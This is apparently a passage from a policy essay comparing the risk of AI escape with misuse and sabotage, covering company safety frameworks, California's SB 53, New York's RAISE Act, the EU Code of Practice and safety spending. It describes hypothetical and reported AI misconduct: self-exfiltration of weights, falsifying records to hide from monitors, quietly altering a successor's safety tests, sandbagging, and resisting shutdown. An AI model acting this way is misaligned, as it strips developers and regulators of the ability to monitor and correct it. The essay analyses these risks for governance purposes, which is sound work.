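Most of the two sides' disagreement is about probability. Suppose both accept a 5% chance that misuse of AI will kill 100 million people in the next decade, which is 5 million expected deaths. An uncontrolled AI that killed all 8 billion people would match this if its probability were

5 million / 8 billion = 0.000625

or 1 in 1,600. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should fear the uncontrolled AI more, at least if they count only deaths. Hubinger's 10% is 160 times higher, although his estimate covers extinction from AI by any route. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a million should worry far more about misuse, and can do so while agreeing that extinction would be worse.

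Neither side can settle this by measurement. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, puts the risk at 10–20% but says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. If so, very low estimates are guesses too. For misuse, people can at least reason from a record of wars, attacks and blocked requests, though it includes no AI-assisted catastrophe.

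The disagreement about severity is narrower, since few people deny that extinction would be worse than a pandemic with survivors. It is harder to compare extinction with outcomes that people survive but can't undo. That ranking again depends on whether we count deaths or lost potential, and anyone who counts lost potential has reason to fear an obedient AI nearly as much as an escaped one.

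## How do company policies and laws rank escape against other harms?

AI companies and legislators have had to write rules without settling whether an escaped AI or an obedient one is the greater danger. In 2023 Anthropic named two main sources of catastrophe, one of which included an AI's ability to replicate. It has since dropped its threshold for replication, and OpenAI treats replication as a subject for further research. The laws also differ. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must report an escape even if it hurt nobody, while a developer in California usually doesn't have to.

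### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as harm caused directly by an AI on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It expected catastrophes to come either from misuse or from "autonomy and replication", where an AI spreads and acts against its designers' wishes.

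A model needed a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or if it could pass at least half of a set of tasks testing the skills needed for replication. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries.

Even then, Anthropic didn't expect a model at this level to escape. It thought the model probably couldn't get past simple security measures or survive outside. It was more worried that somebody would steal the weights and use them as a weapon. It guessed that full replication, where an AI could keep running indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, would belong one level higher. That was also the level for misuse that could kill millions, so it ranked the two about equally.

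Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave replication a lower priority than before. Its two new thresholds were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, and for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. Replication became an example of an ability that might deserve attention once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching that checkpoint would lead to more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger ASL-3.

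Anthropic said the original trigger was "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication at the levels it first considered "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard".

A few months after Anthropic removed its 2023 threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on most of the replication tests in Black and colleagues' study. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that the model would have reached the threshold, but Anthropic seems to have removed it shortly before a model might have reached it. That is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, since a threshold that fairly harmless models can reach is too low. The removal also suited Anthropic, which would otherwise have had to meet a stricter standard.

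In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers at its first AI research threshold came from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and generally didn't depend on stolen weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

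- **Known weapons.** The AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons.** The AI can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- **Sabotage.** The AI has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a way nobody can reverse.
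- **Automated research.** The AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons and AI itself.

Anthropic currently tests for the last of these only in AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if AI development normally becomes nine times more effective each year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one and make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. Anthropic focuses on AI research because it could make all the other dangers develop very quickly.

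Anthropic still treats self-exfiltration as a possible form of sabotage, and it was one of the eight routes in the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Jan Leike's concern about the irreversibility of stolen weights also remains, but it now applies to anything an AI does that people can't undo. This is close to the step view. The thresholds are also less binding now, because Anthropic attaches them to recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

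### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar change. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included model autonomy among the risks it tracked. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI put autonomous replication in a lower tier of "research categories", along with sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). OpenAI thinks abilities in this tier could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

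In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to what he understood to be OpenAI's position, that replication is worrying only if somebody can name a particular harm it would lead to. He thought it was hopeless to defend only against moves people can describe in detail, especially against an autonomous AI. This is the best argument for keeping a replication threshold, because a capable AI may find a route to catastrophe that nobody has described. But the argument applies equally to an AI that stays inside the company, so it doesn't show that replication should rank above sabotage.

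Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in much the same way. Its first version, in May 2024, had a threshold for an AI that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that threshold in February 2025, kept its thresholds for AI research, and added new ones for an AI that reasons well enough to undermine human control.

The events of 2026 may change OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the company is strengthening its safeguards mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking ability but none for escape, so the company changed its practice after an escape that its thresholds didn't cover. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls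 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version of the framework.

### California counts an escape mainly by its results

California's SB 53 regulates developers of the most capable AI models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things:

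- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An escape therefore never counts as a catastrophe by itself. The law applies the same threshold for casualties or damage to all three, so evading control doesn't rank above helping a terrorist. But the definition covers risks as well as actual disasters, so a developer can't ignore an escape that could foreseeably lead to one.

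The reporting rules are separate. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A loss of control causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

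The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a summary of the law, also counts a loss of control that causes major property damage as an incident. Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

These rules treat loss of control more seriously than misuse when the harm is small. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures one person, the developer has to report it. If someone uses an obedient model to make a poison that kills ten people, the developer apparently doesn't have to, because ten deaths is below the minimum for a catastrophic risk.

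Legislators chose to wait for harm in most cases. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need reports to step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe, but most of the final categories give them that chance only after somebody has been hurt. The deception category is an important exception because it requires neither an injury nor an escape. Every three months, developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, which could reveal a problem with a model that never leaves the company.

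### New York drops its reference to escape

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a similar approach. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 counted the theft or escape of model weights as a reportable incident, even if nobody had been hurt, as long as it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act brings some key definitions into line with California's. It also uses California's term "critical safety incident". If New York gives that term the same meaning, developers will have to report a harmless escape only if the model deceived them in the way California describes.

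New York requires faster reporting. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, developers must explain in each report why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of the model. Disclosing internal use should help officials notice dangers inside companies, but only after a developer has decided that an incident qualifies.

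### The European Union and the United Nations

The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Code doesn't rank the four, but its reporting deadlines suggest an order of urgency. A developer has two days to report that its model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's self-exfiltration, and ten days for a death.

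By setting a short deadline, the Code treats escape as urgent, however severe it turns out to be. A short deadline makes sense if a quick response can still prevent further harm, and an escaped model may be making more copies of itself. The drafters didn't necessarily think an escape was worse than a death.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes the EU's definition of loss of control and adds two behaviors that closely follow California's list: evading a developer's or user's controls, and committing serious crimes autonomously. But the definition has no minimum number of casualties, so an escape can count as a loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

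The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a 40-member United Nations panel, advises governments but doesn't regulate companies. The United Nations released the panel's first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July and expects a comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel's definition of loss of control, like the EU's, doesn't require an escape.

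Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation, reports that the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, which an AI can do without leaving its developer's servers. Business Standard (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He doesn't say which danger is greater.

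### A harmless escape that lasts two days

Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server. Its developer finds the copy two days later and deletes it, and nobody has been harmed. If we count the day of the escape as day 0, the rules work out as follows, assuming that each one applies to the developer:

| Rule | Would the developer have to report it? | By when? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as self-exfiltration | Day 7 |
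| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk | Day 17 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably only on the same condition | Day 5 |
| Anthropic's policy | No separate duty to report an escape, but it would probably appear in a Risk Report | The next regular report, or day 32 if it reveals a much greater risk |
| OpenAI's framework | Replication alone crosses no tracked threshold | No deadline |

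Whether a developer must report an escape in California depends on how the model got out. If the model created false records to hide the transfer from its developer's monitors, that would probably count as deception, but the developer would still have to judge whether it showed a higher catastrophic risk. If the model simply used a connection someone had left open, there may be no deception to report. Yet in both cases the model would be running outside its developer's control and could have made just as many copies.

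Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. An unexpected escape might well lead to that conclusion, but Anthropic itself would make the judgment.

All of the legal deadlines depend on when the developer discovers the escape. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that its agents had reached the internet in July. If the developer in this example were equally slow, its EU report wouldn't be due until more than two weeks after the escape, and if it never found the copy, no report would be due.

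If the model instead stayed where it was and spent the two days quietly altering the safety tests for its successor, the EU's rule on self-exfiltration wouldn't apply, although the Code covers other serious cybersecurity breaches. California's deception category probably would apply, and so would Anthropic's sabotage threshold if the damage could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. A developer could therefore have to report the harmless escape only to the EU, and the more dangerous sabotage perhaps only to California.

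### Reporting too late and watching the wrong thing

Rules that wait for harm waste much of the warning an escape provides. Suppose each escape independently has a 5% chance of injuring somebody. The chance that ten escapes happen without any injury is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If only injuries triggered a report, regulators would probably hear about none of the ten escapes. They would miss the chance to learn how models get out and how long developers take to notice, and to warn other developers about the weakness. An escape may be the last point when deleting one copy solves the problem, so learning about it only after an injury could be far too late.

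The opposite mistake is to watch only for escape. No model is known to have copied its weights in the Hugging Face incident, so an alarm for self-exfiltration would not have gone off when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. A broader alarm for leaving the sandbox would have gone off, but it would miss an AI that deliberately did poor safety research or gave a government biased advice. People might also take a long period without escapes as evidence that everything inside the company was going well.

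Some legislators may have wanted harm conditions because broader reporting requirements have drawbacks. Most of the loss-of-control incidents reported last summer were presumably minor. If companies had to report every broken sandbox rule, officials could easily miss a serious incident. Companies might also monitor their models less closely to avoid finding things they would have to report.

Regulators could extend reporting beyond injuries without requiring reports of everything. They could require a quick report when a copy of an AI leaves the developer's hardware, and when an AI tampers with the controls or evidence its developer relies on. Both should be much rarer than minor misbehaviour, and in both cases people may soon lose the chance to correct the problem.

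### What each view means for spending

A company that believes the limit claim should spend nearly all its safety budget on keeping its AI's weights on its own servers. It would limit how much data can leave those servers, restrict access and isolate its test environments. It would have little reason to check whether its AI was sabotaging research, or to block dangerous requests, because it wouldn't expect sabotage or misuse to lead to a catastrophe without an escape.

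Someone who believes only the maximum claim has no such reason to ignore other dangers. An escape might be the worst outcome but very unlikely, and the best use of money depends on how much risk it removes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, escape accounted for a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and routes without an escape for 0.18%. Suppose each $20 million halves whichever risk a company spends it on:

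| Spending | If the risk from escape is 0.1% | If the risk from escape is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| First $20 million | Other routes | Escape |
| Second $20 million | Escape | Escape |
| Third $20 million | Other routes | Other routes |

In the first case, the company starts with the other routes because halving their 0.18% risk removes more than halving the 0.1% risk from escape. The other routes then pose a 0.09% risk, so escape becomes the better target for the next $20 million. In the second case, two rounds of spending reduce the risk from escape from 0.5% to 0.125%, and the other routes are then the larger danger. People who disagree by a factor of five about the risk of escape would still pay for both kinds of protection. Only someone who thought the other routes posed almost no risk would never pay to reduce it.

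Some spending helps with several dangers at once. Securing a model's weights stops the model from escaping and also stops thieves from stealing and misusing it. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models, which could reveal sabotage or preparations for an escape. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic also recommends controls that even a company's chief executive would find hard to get around. These would help against someone secretly building an AI loyal only to them, which security against outside thieves wouldn't prevent.

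The two views differ most over preparing for what happens after an escape. If an escape were bound to end in catastrophe, there would be little point in paying for a response. On the view that escape is only a step towards catastrophe, responders may still have time to find the copies, warn the companies that own the servers and cut off the AI's money, so it is worth paying in advance for emergency contacts, practice exercises and people who can investigate quickly. Most of this work is outside any one developer's control, so governments would have to pay for much of it.
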